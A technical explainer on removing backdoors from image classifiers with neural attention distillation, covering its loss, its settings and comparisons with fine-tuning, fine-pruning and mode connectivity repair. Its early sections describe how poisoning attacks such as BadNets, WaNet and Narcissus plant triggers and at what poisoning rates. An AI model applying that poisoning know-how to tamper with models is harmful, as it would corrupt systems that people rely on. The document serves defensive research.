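# Neural attention distillation and attention relation graph distillation for removing backdoors from neural networks

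## Backdoored image classifiers and what the defender has to work with

A backdoor in an image classifier is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants during training. The classifier labels ordinary images correctly, but it assigns any image containing a particular pattern, the trigger, to a class the attacker chose. Neural attention distillation (NAD) and attention relation graph distillation (ARGD) are two methods for removing a backdoor using a small number of trustworthy images. NAD, introduced by Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021) in *Neural Attention Distillation*, fine-tunes a copy of the backdoored network on those images, then trains the original so that its internal activity resembles the copy's. ARGD, from 2022, also matches the relations between activity at different depths of the network.

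### How poisoning plants a backdoor

Most backdoors enter through the training data. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes the basic procedure. The attacker adds the trigger to a share of the training images and relabels those images as the target class, and training then proceeds as usual. Apart from the trigger, these images have little in common with the target class, so the trigger is the easiest feature for a network to use to fit their labels.

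Li and colleagues tested NAD against a backdoor attack on CIFAR-10, a dataset with 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. The trigger was a 3×3 checkerboard in the bottom right corner, covering nine of the image's 1,024 pixels. After training with 10% of the images altered and relabelled, the network assigned every triggered test image to the target class and still classified 85.65% of ordinary test images correctly.

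Those three percentages are the standard measurements in this field. The 10% is the poisoning rate, the share of the training data that the attacker altered. The 85.65% is the clean accuracy, the share of untriggered test images that the network gets right. The remaining figure, 100%, is the attack success rate (ASR), for which Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, give a precise definition. If $T(x)$ is the image $x$ with the trigger applied and $y$ is its true class, then

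$$\text{ASR} = \Pr\left[f(T(x)) = y_{\text{target}} \mid y \neq y_{\text{target}}\right].$$

The condition on the right excludes images that already belong to the target class. Without it, a perfectly accurate network with no backdoor would have an ASR of about 10% on ten balanced classes, because a tenth of the images belong to the target class. Not every paper states this exclusion. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) defines ASR as the percentage of triggered inputs that the model classifies as the target. Even with the exclusion, a clean network can have an ASR above zero. If it has 85% accuracy and its mistakes spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, it will classify about 1.7% of images from other classes as the target. A repaired network with an ASR of 2% may therefore have no backdoor left.

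Ordinary testing does not reveal a backdoor. In Gu and colleagues' handwritten-digit experiments, the backdoored networks' error rate on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of an honestly trained network. They also backdoored a traffic-sign detector, which then labelled a photographed stop sign with a yellow Post-it note on it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. In another of their traffic-sign networks, they found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that became active only when the trigger was present, a finding that several repair methods build on.

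### The attacks

Later sections refer to eight attacks by name. Besides BadNets, three of them relabel the poisoned images:

- Trojan uses a small visible square, like BadNets, but the attacker computes its pixel values from a trained network instead of choosing them freely.
- Blend (or Blended), which comes from Chen and colleagues, lays a cartoon or a random-noise pattern faintly over the whole image.
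- WaNet warps the whole image slightly, so the pixel changes differ from one image to the next. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorBench*, a benchmark of 20 attacks and 32 defences, class its trigger as invisible and note that the attacker must control the training process as well as the data.

Relabelling can expose an attack, because anyone who inspects the data can find a photograph of a dog labelled "bird". Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 clean images and used it to rank 50,000 training images, 100 of them poisoned, by how suspicious they were. About 20 of the poisoned images were among the top 300.

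Clean-label attacks avoid this by altering only images that already belong to the target class. The obvious version, which simply adds a trigger to those images, works badly, because the network can fit their labels from ordinary features and has little use for the trigger. In the tests that Turner and colleagues ran, only one class passed 50% ASR even at 25% poisoning. Four clean-label attacks come up later, each with a different way around the difficulty or a different kind of trigger:

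- The clean-label attack with adversarial noise (CL or LC in tables) is Turner and colleagues' own. It adds small, computed pixel changes that make the poisoned images hard to classify, so that the network falls back on a patch in the corner.
- SIG covers the image with faint sinusoidal stripes.
- Refool uses a trigger that resembles a natural reflection, as if the camera had taken the picture through glass.
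- Narcissus, from Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *Narcissus*, computes a trigger that resembles the features by which networks recognise the target class, where earlier attacks used an arbitrary pattern.

The table gives the settings. The poisoning rates come from Li and colleagues' tests, except the one for Narcissus, which comes from Zeng and colleagues.

| Attack | Area of the trigger | Labels | Poisoning rate |
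|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Corner patch | Changed | 10% |
| Trojan | Small square | Changed | 5% |
| Blend | Whole image | Changed | 10% |
| WaNet | Whole image | Changed | Varies by study |
| CL | Corner patch, plus noise in training | Correct | 8% |
| SIG | Whole image | Correct | 8% |
| Refool | Whole image | Correct | 8% |
| Narcissus | Whole image | Correct | 0.05% |

Poisoning rates for clean-label attacks need careful reading because these attacks alter only images in the target class. That class makes up a tenth of CIFAR-10, so if the 8% for CL and SIG refers to the whole training set, as it does for BadNets, the attacker altered four fifths of the class. Narcissus at 0.05% would alter 25 images. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset, Zeng and colleagues report an ASR of 85.81% at that rate, compared with 1.72% for earlier clean-label attacks. Their attacker needs training images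 only from the target class.

### The defender's position

The defender gets a trained network from a contractor or an online repository, with full access to its weights and enough computing power to train it further. The defender also has a clean set, a small collection of correctly labelled images that the attacker never touched. This set is usually 1 to 5% of the size of the training set, or 500 to 2,500 images for CIFAR-10. The defender does not have the poisoned training data and does not know the trigger or the target class.

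Such assumptions are common. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that nearly 60% of the defences operate after training; they describe access to a clean holdout set as standard. Assumptions about the attacker vary more. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, let the attacker change the data, the training procedure and even individual weights, and deny the attacker only the defender's clean images, though most of the attacks above need far less control.

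The defender can measure clean accuracy but not ASR, because measuring ASR requires the trigger, which the defender does not have. The defender must therefore choose a repair's settings without knowing whether the backdoor is gone.

Training a new network from scratch works poorly with so little data. In *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2020), a new network trained on 2,500 clean CIFAR-10 images reached 50% accuracy, and one trained on 250 images reached 30%. The backdoored networks to be repaired had accuracies of 85% and 87% on clean images. The defender therefore needs to remove the backdoor while keeping the rest of what the network has learned.

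### Three simpler repairs

Fine-tuning is the simplest defense. The defender continues training the network on the clean set, usually at a low learning rate. Liu and colleagues explain that this can fail because a neuron that responds only to the trigger outputs zero on every clean image, so changing its weights does not affect the loss and gradient descent does not update them. On their speech-recognition network, fine-tuning cut the ASR only from 77% to 43.5%. On a traffic-sign detector, where any wrong answer counted as a success for the attacker, the ASR fell from 99% to 92%. But on their face-recognition network it fell from 100% to zero, so dormant neurons do not preserve the backdoor in every case.

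The amount of clean data also matters, and again the effect depends on the network. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a backdoored ResNet on photographs of house numbers and got an ASR of 14% with 2,500 clean images but 63% with 250. When they fine-tuned a VGG network on CIFAR-10, the ASR stayed below 3% with every number of clean images they tried, but clean accuracy dropped from 84% with 2,500 images to 46% with 50, presumably because the network overfitted to the few examples it had.

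Fine-pruning, also from Liu and colleagues, removes the dormant neurons directly. The defender runs the clean set through the network, records the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer, and deletes neurons, starting with the least active, until accuracy drops past a threshold. Fine-tuning then recovers some of the lost accuracy. On the speech network, fine-pruning reduced the ASR to 2%.

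Pruning relies on the backdoor using neurons that clean images do not activate. Liu and colleagues built an attack that prevents this by confining clean and backdoor behaviour to the same neurons. Against this attack, pruning alone did not remove the backdoor from the face-recognition network until clean accuracy had fallen below 23%. The combined method still worked because clean images activated the neurons that carried the backdoor, which allowed fine-tuning to change them. Small networks may produce the same overlap even if the attacker does not aim for it. Li and colleagues suspect this happened in the network they used for NAD, whose last convolutional layer has few neurons.

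Mode connectivity repair (MCR), the method of Zhao and colleagues, starts from a geometric fact about trained networks. Two networks with the same architecture, seen as two points $w_1$ and $w_2$ in the space of all possible weights, can usually be joined by a curve along which accuracy stays high. MCR uses a curve with one adjustable point $\theta$:

$$\phi_\theta(t) = (1-t)^2 w_1 + 2t(1-t)\,\theta + t^2 w_2, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1.$$

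The defender repeatedly samples $t$, computes the clean-set loss of the network at that point on the curve, and adjusts $\theta$ to reduce that loss. The endpoints are two backdoored networks, or one backdoored network and its fine-tuned copy. Networks a short way along the curve can lose the backdoor, even though the endpoints keep theirs. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, with a clean set of 2,500 images, the network at $t = 0.1$ had an ASR of 1.1% and a clean accuracy of 88%.

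MCR's clean accuracy also depends on the size of the clean set. It fell to 77% with 250 images and 63% with 50, though that was still 17 points better than fine-tuning. The other drawback is that MCR takes more computation. In their comparison, Li and colleagues trained the curve for 100 epochs (passes through the clean set) but fine-tuned for 10 epochs for NAD.

### Knowledge distillation and attention transfer

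NAD adapts a technique that had nothing to do with security. In knowledge distillation one network, the student, learns to imitate another, the teacher. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, used it to compress large models into small ones. The student trains on the teacher's full set of class probabilities, which carry more information than the correct label alone: a picture of a BMW is far more likely to pass for a garbage truck than for a carrot. Because a confident teacher gives nearly all the probability to one class, they soften the output. With $z_i$ as the network's raw score for class $i$, the softened probability is

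$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)},$$

and a higher temperature $T$ spreads the probability more evenly. On handwritten digits, a small network made 146 test errors with ordinary training and 74 after distillation from a large one that made 67.

In another experiment, Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the student's training images, and after a correction to one bias term the student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. Distillation can therefore pass on a teacher's behaviour for inputs that the student never encounters in training. Traces of a backdoor might pass to the student in the same way if the defender's teacher is itself a formerly backdoored network.

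*Paying More Attention to Attention* (Zagoruyko and Komodakis, 2016) moved the imitation from the network's output to its internal attention maps. In this literature, an attention map is a summary of ordinary convolutional activations and adds no parameters to the network. It differs from the self-attention of transformers, in which a model computes how strongly each part of its input should draw on the others.

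A convolutional layer produces a block of numbers $A$ with $C$ channels, each a grid of height $H$ and width $W$. An attention map collapses the channels into a single grid, most often by summing squares:

$$F(A) = \sum_{i=1}^{C} |A_i|^2.$$

A position in the grid gets a high value if many channels respond there or a few respond strongly. This assumes that the size of an activation indicates how much it matters for the given image. In a face-recognition network, Zagoruyko and Komodakis found that maps from the middle layers were brightest around the eyes, nose and lips, while maps from the top layers covered the whole face.

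Attention transfer trains the student to classify correctly and to produce maps like the teacher's. If $s_j$ and $t_j$ are the student's and teacher's maps at location $j$ in the network, each written out as a vector and scaled to length 1, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \frac{\beta}{2} \sum_j \left\| s_j - t_j \right\|_2 .$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the standard classification loss, and the distillation weight $\beta$ sets how much the comparison between maps contributes to the total loss. Dividing each map by its length removes differences in overall magnitude, so the comparison covers only how activity is distributed over the image. Zagoruyko and Komodakis stress that training depends on this normalisation.

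The locations $j$ are usually the ends of residual groups. A ResNet is a convolutional network built from small blocks, each with a shortcut that carries its input past the block's layers. A residual group is a run of consecutive blocks whose outputs share the same height and width. The network in most of the NAD experiments, WRN-16-1, has three such groups, so it yields three maps per image. Its last group outputs 64 channels of 8×8 values, or 4,096 numbers, which the map reduces to 64.

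A student can learn more from a teacher's attention maps than from its full activations, even though the maps contain less detail. When Zagoruyko and Komodakis trained a WRN-16-1 student on CIFAR-10 with a wider teacher, copying the attention maps lowered the student's error from 8.77% to 7.93%, while copying the full activations lowered it only to 8.51%. Ordinary knowledge distillation lowered it further, to 7.41%, but attention transfer did better with two deeper teachers. On the much larger ImageNet dataset, attention transfer lowered a ResNet-18's error from 30.4% to 29.3%, and they could not get knowledge distillation to help.

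All of these experiments used a stronger teacher to make a weaker student more accurate. In NAD, the teacher is normally a fine-tuned copy of the backdoored student, and its clean accuracy is no higher than the student's and may be slightly lower.

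## How neural attention distillation works

NAD fine-tunes a copy of the backdoored network on clean images, then fine-tunes the original on the same images. The copy serves only as the teacher, and it may well keep part of the backdoor.

### The algorithm

The procedure that Li and colleagues describe needs only the backdoored network and the clean set:

1. Copy the backdoored network and set the original aside, unchanged.
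2. Fine-tune the copy on the clean set with the ordinary classification loss. The result is the teacher.
3. Freeze the teacher, so that its weights no longer change.
4. Take the original network, with its backdoor intact, as the student. Draw a batch of images from the same clean set and run the batch through both networks.
5. At the end of each residual group, collapse each network's activations into an attention map, scale the map to length 1, and measure the distance between the student's map and the teacher's.
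6. Multiply the sum of these distances by β, add the student's classification loss, and update the student's weights to reduce the total.
7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 for a fixed number of epochs and keep the student.

Setting β to zero turns steps 4 to 7 into plain fine-tuning, so the same training code can produce both the teacher and the repaired student.

The student starts from the backdoored weights. If it started from the teacher's weights, its attention maps would match the teacher's exactly and the attention loss would start at zero. Training code usually shifts and flips images at random, so both networks must receive the same version of each image. Otherwise, their maps would not line up.

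### From activations to attention maps

Li and colleagues consider three attention operators, or ways of collapsing a layer's channels into one map. With $F^l$ as the activations at the end of residual group $l$ and $F^l_i$ as the $i$-th of its $C$ channels, they are

$$\mathcal{A}_{\text{sum}}(F^l) = \sum_{i=1}^{C} |F^l_i|, \qquad \mathcal{A}^p_{\text{sum}}(F^l) = \sum_{i=1}^{C} |F^l_i|^p, \qquad \mathcal{A}^p_{\text{mean}}(F^l) = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C} |F^l_i|^p .$$

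The absolute value and the power apply to each activation before the sum over channels, so a strongly negative activation counts as much as a strongly positive one. The sums come from Zagoruyko and Komodakis, who also tried a map that keeps only the strongest channel at each position. Li and colleagues left out that map and added the mean.

A larger exponent $p$ gives the largest activations more weight in the map. Suppose two channels have the values 2 and 2 at one position, and 4 and 0 at another. Both positions get 4 in the map when $p = 1$, but when $p = 2$ the first gets 8 and the second gets 16, so the map gives more weight to the position where one channel has all the activity. Zagoruyko and Komodakis found that the details of an object's shape fade from the map as $p$ increases, leaving the few regions with the strongest response. NAD uses the squared sum, $\mathcal{A}^2_{\text{sum}}$,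 by default.

Using the sum or the mean should make no difference, because the mean is the sum divided by $C$, and the next step divides each map by its own length, which cancels any constant factor. Li and colleagues still measured somewhat different ASRs for the two, presumably because of variation between training runs or some detail of the code.

Because the attention map has no channel dimension, the teacher can be wider than the student or have a different number of layers. Only the height and width have to match, and if they differ, the defender can interpolate one map to the size of the other.

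### The loss

NAD uses the attention transfer loss with two small changes: Li and colleagues drop the factor of ½ in front of β, and they write the average over the clean set explicitly. The term for one residual group is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NAD}}(F_T^l, F_S^l) = \left\| \frac{\mathcal{A}(F_T^l)}{\|\mathcal{A}(F_T^l)\|_2} - \frac{\mathcal{A}(F_S^l)}{\|\mathcal{A}(F_S^l)\|_2} \right\|_2 .$$

The subscripts $T$ and $S$ stand for teacher and student, and $\|\cdot\|_2$ is the ordinary Euclidean length. With $K$ residual groups, the total loss is

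$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[ \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}(F_S(x), y) + \beta \sum_{l=1}^{K} \mathcal{L}_{\text{NAD}}\big(F_T^l(x), F_S^l(x)\big) \right].$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the clean set, $x$ is an image and $y$ is its correct label. The cross-entropy $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the negative logarithm of the student's predicted probability for the correct class.

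The cross-entropy term uses the labels of clean images to keep the student accurate on them. The attention term uses the teacher's attention maps instead of labels. It acts directly on the student's intermediate layers, which the cross-entropy term affects only through the final output.

### A worked example

Take a layer with two channels, each a 2×2 grid, and suppose that one clean image produces these activations:

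| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student, channel 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Student, channel 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Teacher, channel 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Teacher, channel 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The student responds mainly in the bottom right corner and the teacher mainly in the top left. Squaring and adding over the channels gives the map (2, 0, 0, 25) for the student, since 1² + 1² = 2 and 3² + 4² = 25. The teacher's map is (8, 0, 0, 2). Dividing each by its length gives

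$$\frac{(2,0,0,25)}{\sqrt{629}} \approx (0.080,\,0,\,0,\,0.997), \qquad \frac{(8,0,0,2)}{\sqrt{68}} \approx (0.970,\,0,\,0,\,0.243),$$

and the loss is the distance between them:

$$\sqrt{(0.080-0.970)^2 + (0.997-0.243)^2} \approx 1.17 .$$

With $p = 1$ the maps are (2, 0, 0, 7) and (4, 0, 0, 2), and the same calculation gives a loss of 0.81. With $p = 4$ they are (2, 0, 0, 337) and (32, 0, 0, 2), and the loss is 1.37. The activations are the same in all three cases. Raising $p$ concentrates each map on the position with its largest value, and the loss grows because that position differs between the two networks. If it were the same in both, a large enough $p$ would shrink the loss towards zero.

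The loss can never exceed √2, or about 1.41. For two vectors $s$ and $t$ of length 1,

$$\|s - t\|_2^2 = 2 - 2\, s \cdot t ,$$

and since no entry of an attention map is negative, the product $s \cdot t$ lies between 0 and 1. The loss is zero when the maps have the same shape, and it reaches √2 when they do not overlap anywhere.

In this example, doubling every activation in the student leaves the loss at 1.17 because of the scaling. Replacing the student's bottom-right activations of 3 and 4 with 5 and 0 also leaves the loss unchanged, because 3² + 4² and 5² + 0² both equal 25. The student can therefore match the teacher's map with quite different activations in its individual channels.

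The gradient of the loss shows how training would change the student. Increasing either of its top-left activations lowers the loss by about 0.065 per unit, while reducing the bottom-right activations of 3 and 4 lowers it by about 0.015 and 0.021 per unit. In this case the attention term mostly strengthens the student's response where the teacher has one, and weakens the misplaced response more slowly.

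With squared maps, the attention loss gives each activation a gradient proportional to its value, because the derivative of $F^2$ is $2F$. An activation of zero therefore gets no gradient from this loss, whatever the teacher's map contains at that position. Neural attention distillation thus has the same problem with dormant backdoor neurons as plain fine-tuning.

### Why β is so large

The published values of β run from 500 to 20,000, much larger than the formula as printed would require. With three residual groups, the distillation term is at most 3√2, or 4.24, before it is multiplied by β. A network that guesses evenly among ten classes has a cross-entropy of ln 10, or 2.30, so a β of around 1 would put the two terms on a similar scale.

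The likely explanation is a difference in scaling. Zagoruyko and Komodakis set β to 1,000 divided by both the number of elements in the map and the batch size, which they say usually comes to about 0.1. With an 8×8 map and a batch of 128 images, for example, β is 0.12. This division turns a sum over all positions and images into an average. Code that already takes the average needs β = 1,000 instead, so NAD's values make sense if its code averages the squared differences.

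Averaging makes the attention loss very small. The squared distance between two scaled maps is at most 2, so its average over positions is at most 0.031 for an 8×8 map and 0.002 for a 32×32 map. Real values are probably much lower, because the teacher began as a copy of the student and their maps on clean images should already be similar. If $s \cdot t$ is 0.95, the squared distance is 0.1, which averages to 0.0016 on an 8×8 map. A student that gives the correct class a probability of 90% has a cross-entropy of 0.105, about 67 times as much. The attention term would therefore hardly affect training with β at 1, but raising β to 1,000 increases its contribution to 1.6, which is more than the classification loss.

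The printed formula has a single β, but implementations use a separate one for each residual group. The documentation for BackdoorBench's version of the method, *defense.nad*, lists three weights, along with the exponent $p$, the number of epochs for the teacher, and an option to load an existing teacher. In *Supplementary Material of “BackdoorBench”*, Wu, Chen and colleagues report weights of 500, 1,000 and 1,000, and state that they used the code and recommended settings that NAD's developers released.

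These weights look nearly equal, but in WRN-16-1 the maps differ in size. If the code averages over positions, the effective weight on a given squared distance is β divided by the number of positions:

| Residual group | Map size | β | β per position |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 32×32 | 500 | 0.49 |
| Second | 16×16 | 1,000 | 3.9 |
| Third | 8×8 | 1,000 | 15.6 |

The same mismatch would then add 32 times as much to the loss in the last group as in the first. A defender writing a new implementation cannot copy a published β without checking whether the original code sums or averages, and whether it squares the distance.

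### The published recipe

Li and colleagues match attention maps at the end of all three residual groups of WRN-16-1. The BackdoorBench settings keep the size of the clean set and the squared maps but train the student for much longer:

| Setting | Li and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Clean set | 5% | 5% |
| Teacher training | 10 epochs | 10 epochs |
| Student training | 10 epochs | 100 epochs (200 on Tiny-ImageNet) |
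| Batch size | 64 | 256 |
| Optimiser | SGD, momentum 0.9 | SGD, momentum 0.9 |
| Learning rate | 0.1, divided by 10 every two epochs | Cosine schedule on most datasets |
| Weight decay | 0.0001 | 0.0005 |
| Exponent $p$ | 2 | 2 |
| β | Chosen separately for each attack | 500, 1,000 and 1,000 |

SGD (stochastic gradient descent) updates the weights after each batch. Momentum adds part of the previous update to the current one, and weight decay pulls all weights slightly towards zero.

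With 2,500 clean images in batches of 64, the student gets 40 updates per epoch and 400 in total. The learning rate is 0.1 for the first 80 updates and 0.01 for the next 80, and it falls to 0.00001 by the last two epochs. Nearly all of the change in the student's weights therefore happens early.

A learning rate of 0.1 is high for fine-tuning. Gao, Bai and colleagues (2023) used the same rate to train backdoored networks from scratch in *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset*. Fine-tuning at this rate badly disrupts the student at first. In one of Li and colleagues' runs against BadNets, clean accuracy fell from 85.86% to 47.25% after the first epoch, then rose to 77.91% after the second and 81.12% after the third. When Gao and colleagues re-ran NAD on ResNet-18 networks, they lowered the rate for fine-tuning the teacher to 0.01 on CIFAR-10 and the traffic-sign dataset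 GTSRB, but kept it at 0.1 for larger images.

Li and colleagues randomly alter the clean images each time they use them. They pad each image by four pixels on every side and crop it back to its original size at a random position, flip some images horizontally, and apply Cutout, which blanks out a 9×9-pixel square, or up to 8% of a 32×32 image. They applied the same changes in their fine-tuning baseline, so the augmentation did not give NAD an advantage in the comparison.

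Li and colleagues set β separately for each attack, but the appendix table they cite for details lists only the attack settings, not the values of β. They give values only for an extra experiment that moved the BadNets trigger to the centre of the image, where they used 20,000 for the full-strength trigger and 10,000 for fainter ones. Gao and colleagues found that NAD is sensitive to β and tried eight values from 500 to 10,000 to find the best result. Wu and colleagues kept one setting throughout, partly because a defender has no rule for finding the best value in each case. This is more realistic, since a defender does not know which attack is present.

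The repair takes little compute. The teacher and the student each train for ten epochs on 2,500 images, which together equals one pass through the full CIFAR-10 training set of 50,000 images. Gao and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 networks for 200 such passes. Wu and colleagues count one forward and one backward pass per batch for fine-tuning, and two forward passes and one backward pass for distillation, because the teacher also processes each batch. A backward pass takes roughly twice as long as a forward pass, so NAD with equal numbers of epochs for teacher and student takes about 2.3 times as long as fine-tuning alone.

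### Training without the trigger

Neither stage of NAD uses triggered images. Li and colleagues use them only afterwards, to measure the ASR and draw attention maps of the repaired network. The defender can also run NAD without first establishing that the network has a backdoor. Some other repair methods depend on a guess at the trigger. Neural Cleanse, one of the defences in BackdoorBench, searches for a small pattern that could be the trigger and prunes the network only if it finds one. Wu and colleagues ran it five times with different random seeds and found that the search sometimes missed the backdoor, which left the ASR high.

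It is hard to see why NAD should remove a backdoor when it uses only clean images. The teacher's attention maps on these images don't directly show how it responds to the trigger, and the attention loss can change the student's response to the trigger only indirectly, through weights that also affect clean images. Li and colleagues argue that combining the channels in one map sends gradient to backdoor neurons even when clean images do not activate them. But with their default maps, which square the activations, an activation of zero receives no gradient.

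## Choosing the teacher, the layers, the loss weight and the stopping point

A defender using NAD has to choose the teacher network, how and where to compute the attention maps, the size of β, and how long to train. Li and colleagues varied most of these settings one at a time. Most of the tests used CIFAR-10, a WRN-16-1 student and 5% clean data, and several used only BadNets. BadNets is fairly easy to remove (ordinary fine-tuning cut its ASR from 100% to 17.18% on the same network), so a setting that works against it may fail against a more persistent backdoor.

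### The teacher

Li and colleagues built four teacher-student pairs from three networks: the backdoored network, the same network after fine-tuning on the clean set, and a network trained from scratch on the clean set.

| Teacher | Student | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | Backdoored | The standard method, with an average ASR of about 7% |
| Backdoored | Fine-tuned | ASR falls only slightly |
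| Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned | ASR falls sharply |
| Trained from scratch | Backdoored | Average ASR falls by more than 80%, with a large loss of clean accuracy |

The second pair is a control. The student has already been fine-tuned, and the attention loss pulls its maps back towards those of a network with the full backdoor. The ASR barely improves, so matching attention maps removes a backdoor only if the teacher is cleaner than the network the attacker supplied.

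The good result for the third pair is harder to explain. If teacher and student are copies of one fine-tuned network, their maps agree at the start and the attention loss is zero. After that, the attention loss can only keep the student's maps close to the teacher's while the classification loss continues the fine-tuning. But in a separate test on BadNets, repeated fine-tuning did no better than a single round. The two networks may have come from separate fine-tuning runs, in which case their maps would have differed from the start. The student's fine-tuning before distillation may also account for part of the low ASR.

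A teacher trained from scratch has no backdoor to pass on, and its architecture can differ from the student's. Li and colleagues tested five such teachers against BadNets. In a name such as WRN-40-2, 40 is the number of layers and 2 is the width, meaning twice the basic number of channels. The student was always a WRN-16-1 that began with an ASR of 100% and a clean accuracy of 85.65%.

| Teacher | Teacher's clean accuracy | Student's ASR after NAD | Student's clean accuracy after NAD |
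|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-10-2 | 63.78% | 4.68% | 78.36% |
| WRN-16-1 | 61.21% | 4.55% | 74.53% |
| WRN-16-2 | 64.25% | 3.04% | 78.68% |
| WRN-40-1 | 63.35% | 2.95% | 78.87% |
| WRN-40-2 | 64.53% | 3.74% | 79.07% |

These teachers misclassify more than a third of clean images, yet all five bring the ASR below 5%. Ordinary classification errors can explain most of the remaining ASR. With one of these teachers, the distilled network had 78.87% accuracy and an ASR of 2.95%. A clean network with the same accuracy would have an ASR of about 2.3% if its mistakes were spread evenly over the wrong classes.

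A poor classifier can do this because NAD uses only the teacher's attention maps, not its predictions, and training on 2,500 clean images does not teach a network to respond strongly to a checkerboard in the corner. The teacher trained from scratch also did not start as a copy of the student, so their maps probably differ more at first than those of a backdoored network and its fine-tuned copy. Closing that gap would require larger changes to the student's weights, which are more likely to disrupt the backdoor. Li and colleagues did not measure the initial gap, so this second explanation is a conjecture.

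The same maps lower the student's accuracy. A teacher that learned from so few images responds to the wrong parts of many of them, and the attention loss trains the student to do the same. The classification loss and the student's original weights limit the damage, so every student ended 13 to 16 points more accurate than its teacher. Still, against BadNets, the WRN-16-1 student finished at 74.53% accuracy with a scratch-trained WRN-16-1 teacher, compared with 81.17% with the standard fine-tuned teacher. The ASRs were almost the same, at 4.55% and 4.77% respectively.

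A larger teacher helps only a little. WRN-40-2 has roughly twelve times as many weights as WRN-16-1, but its own accuracy was 3.3 points higher, because both were trained on the same 2,500 images.

A teacher trained from scratch looks more attractive in two situations. The first is when the attack survives fine-tuning, because the standard fine-tuned teacher then keeps much of the backdoor. On the Trojan attack, where standard NAD left an ASR of 19.63%, the scratch-trained teacher did better. The second is when the defender has more clean data. With 20% of the training set, the scratch-trained teacher gave an ASR 0.15 points lower than the fine-tuned one, and the gap in clean accuracy shrank to 2.5 points. Li and colleagues still preferred fine-tuning at that size, which seems right because the difference in ASR is so small.

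*Fed-NAD* adapts neural attention distillation to federated learning, in which several parties train a shared model without pooling their data. Each honest participant trains a teacher on its own clean data, then uses that teacher to repair the shared model. This makes sense if a participant has enough data to train a reasonable network by itself.

### The attention operator

To compare ways of collapsing the channels into one map, Li and colleagues ran NAD for five epochs against BadNets with four operators:

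| Operator | ASR after epoch 5 | Clean accuracy after epoch 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of absolute values | 12.28% | 81.50% |
| Mean of squares | 4.60% | 81.30% |
| Sum of absolute values | 6.89% | 81.46% |
| Sum of squares | 4.21% | 81.55% |

Neural Attention Distillation uses the sum of squares, which has the lowest attack success rate (ASR) and the highest accuracy in its comparison table. But the table compares only two distinct methods, because a sum and a mean give the same attention map once it is scaled to length 1. A run with a sum and a run with a mean should therefore produce the same network, apart from rounding errors, if they start from the same weights and draw the same batches.

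The four rows are thus better read as two runs with $p = 1$ and two with $p = 2$. The runs with $p = 1$ differ by 5.39 points of ASR, and those with $p = 2$ differ by 0.39. If the code is responsible, the cause could be a small constant added to prevent division by zero, which would affect the mean more because its values are smaller.

Results do vary between runs. In different tables, Li and colleagues give ASRs of 4.77%, 4.21% and 3.81% for NAD with the squared sum against BadNets. These differ by only about one point, so a gap of more than five points between equivalent operators is surprisingly large and could plausibly come from a difference in code.

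Squaring is a sensible default, but the evidence for it is weaker than it first appears from the table. Both squared runs had a lower ASR than both unsquared runs at every epoch, and their final ASR averaged 4.4%, compared with 9.6% for the unsquared runs. But that difference is about as large as the unexplained gap between the two unsquared runs. Sum or mean can be used, whichever is more convenient.

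### The layers

NAD takes an attention map at the end of each residual group, as Zagoruyko and Komodakis did. The shortcut has rejoined the main path by then, so the map is computed from everything the next group receives. A map taken inside a block would leave out whatever the shortcut carries past that point.

The ends of groups are also natural places to match networks of different depths. WRN-16-1 has two blocks in each group and WRN-40-1 has six, but both have three groups, and corresponding groups have outputs of the same height and width. A 40-layer teacher can therefore guide a 16-layer student without resizing the maps.

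Li and colleagues did not test whether matching only one or two of the groups would be enough. Their evidence on individual layers comes from the squared-sum maps of one BadNets image and one CL image, both with a trigger in the bottom right corner. In the backdoored networks, the maps at all three depths concentrated on the trigger.

The repaired networks differed most clearly in the third and deepest group. For the BadNets image, fine-tuning, MCR and NAD all left almost no activity in the corner. For the CL image, only MCR and NAD did, and NAD produced a stronger response than MCR across the rest of the image. The deepest group matters most for the prediction because WRN-16-1 averages its output over all positions and passes the result straight to the final classification layer, so any remaining response to the trigger can directly affect the predicted class.

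Li and colleagues suggest using such maps to judge whether a repair has worked, but their own results show that the map for a single image can look clean when the repair is incomplete. MCR's map for the CL image looked clean, yet MCR left that attack with an ASR of 32.95%, so about a third of triggered images still reached the target class. A defender also cannot draw these maps without a triggered image, which makes them useful for research but of little help in an actual repair.

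Other architectures require a fresh choice of layers. BackdoorBench covers eight, including PreAct-ResNet18 (a ResNet with its normalisation and activation steps in a different order), VGG19 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. The documentation for BackdoorBench's version of NAD describes its three weights only as those for the first, second and third layer, without identifying the layers in each architecture. There is no automatic translation from WRN-16-1:

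- PreAct-ResNet18 has four residual groups, so three weights cannot cover all of them if each weight applies to one group.
- VGG19 has no shortcuts and hence no residual groups. The nearest equivalent is the run of convolutional layers before each pooling step, which reduces the height and width, and VGG19 has five of these.
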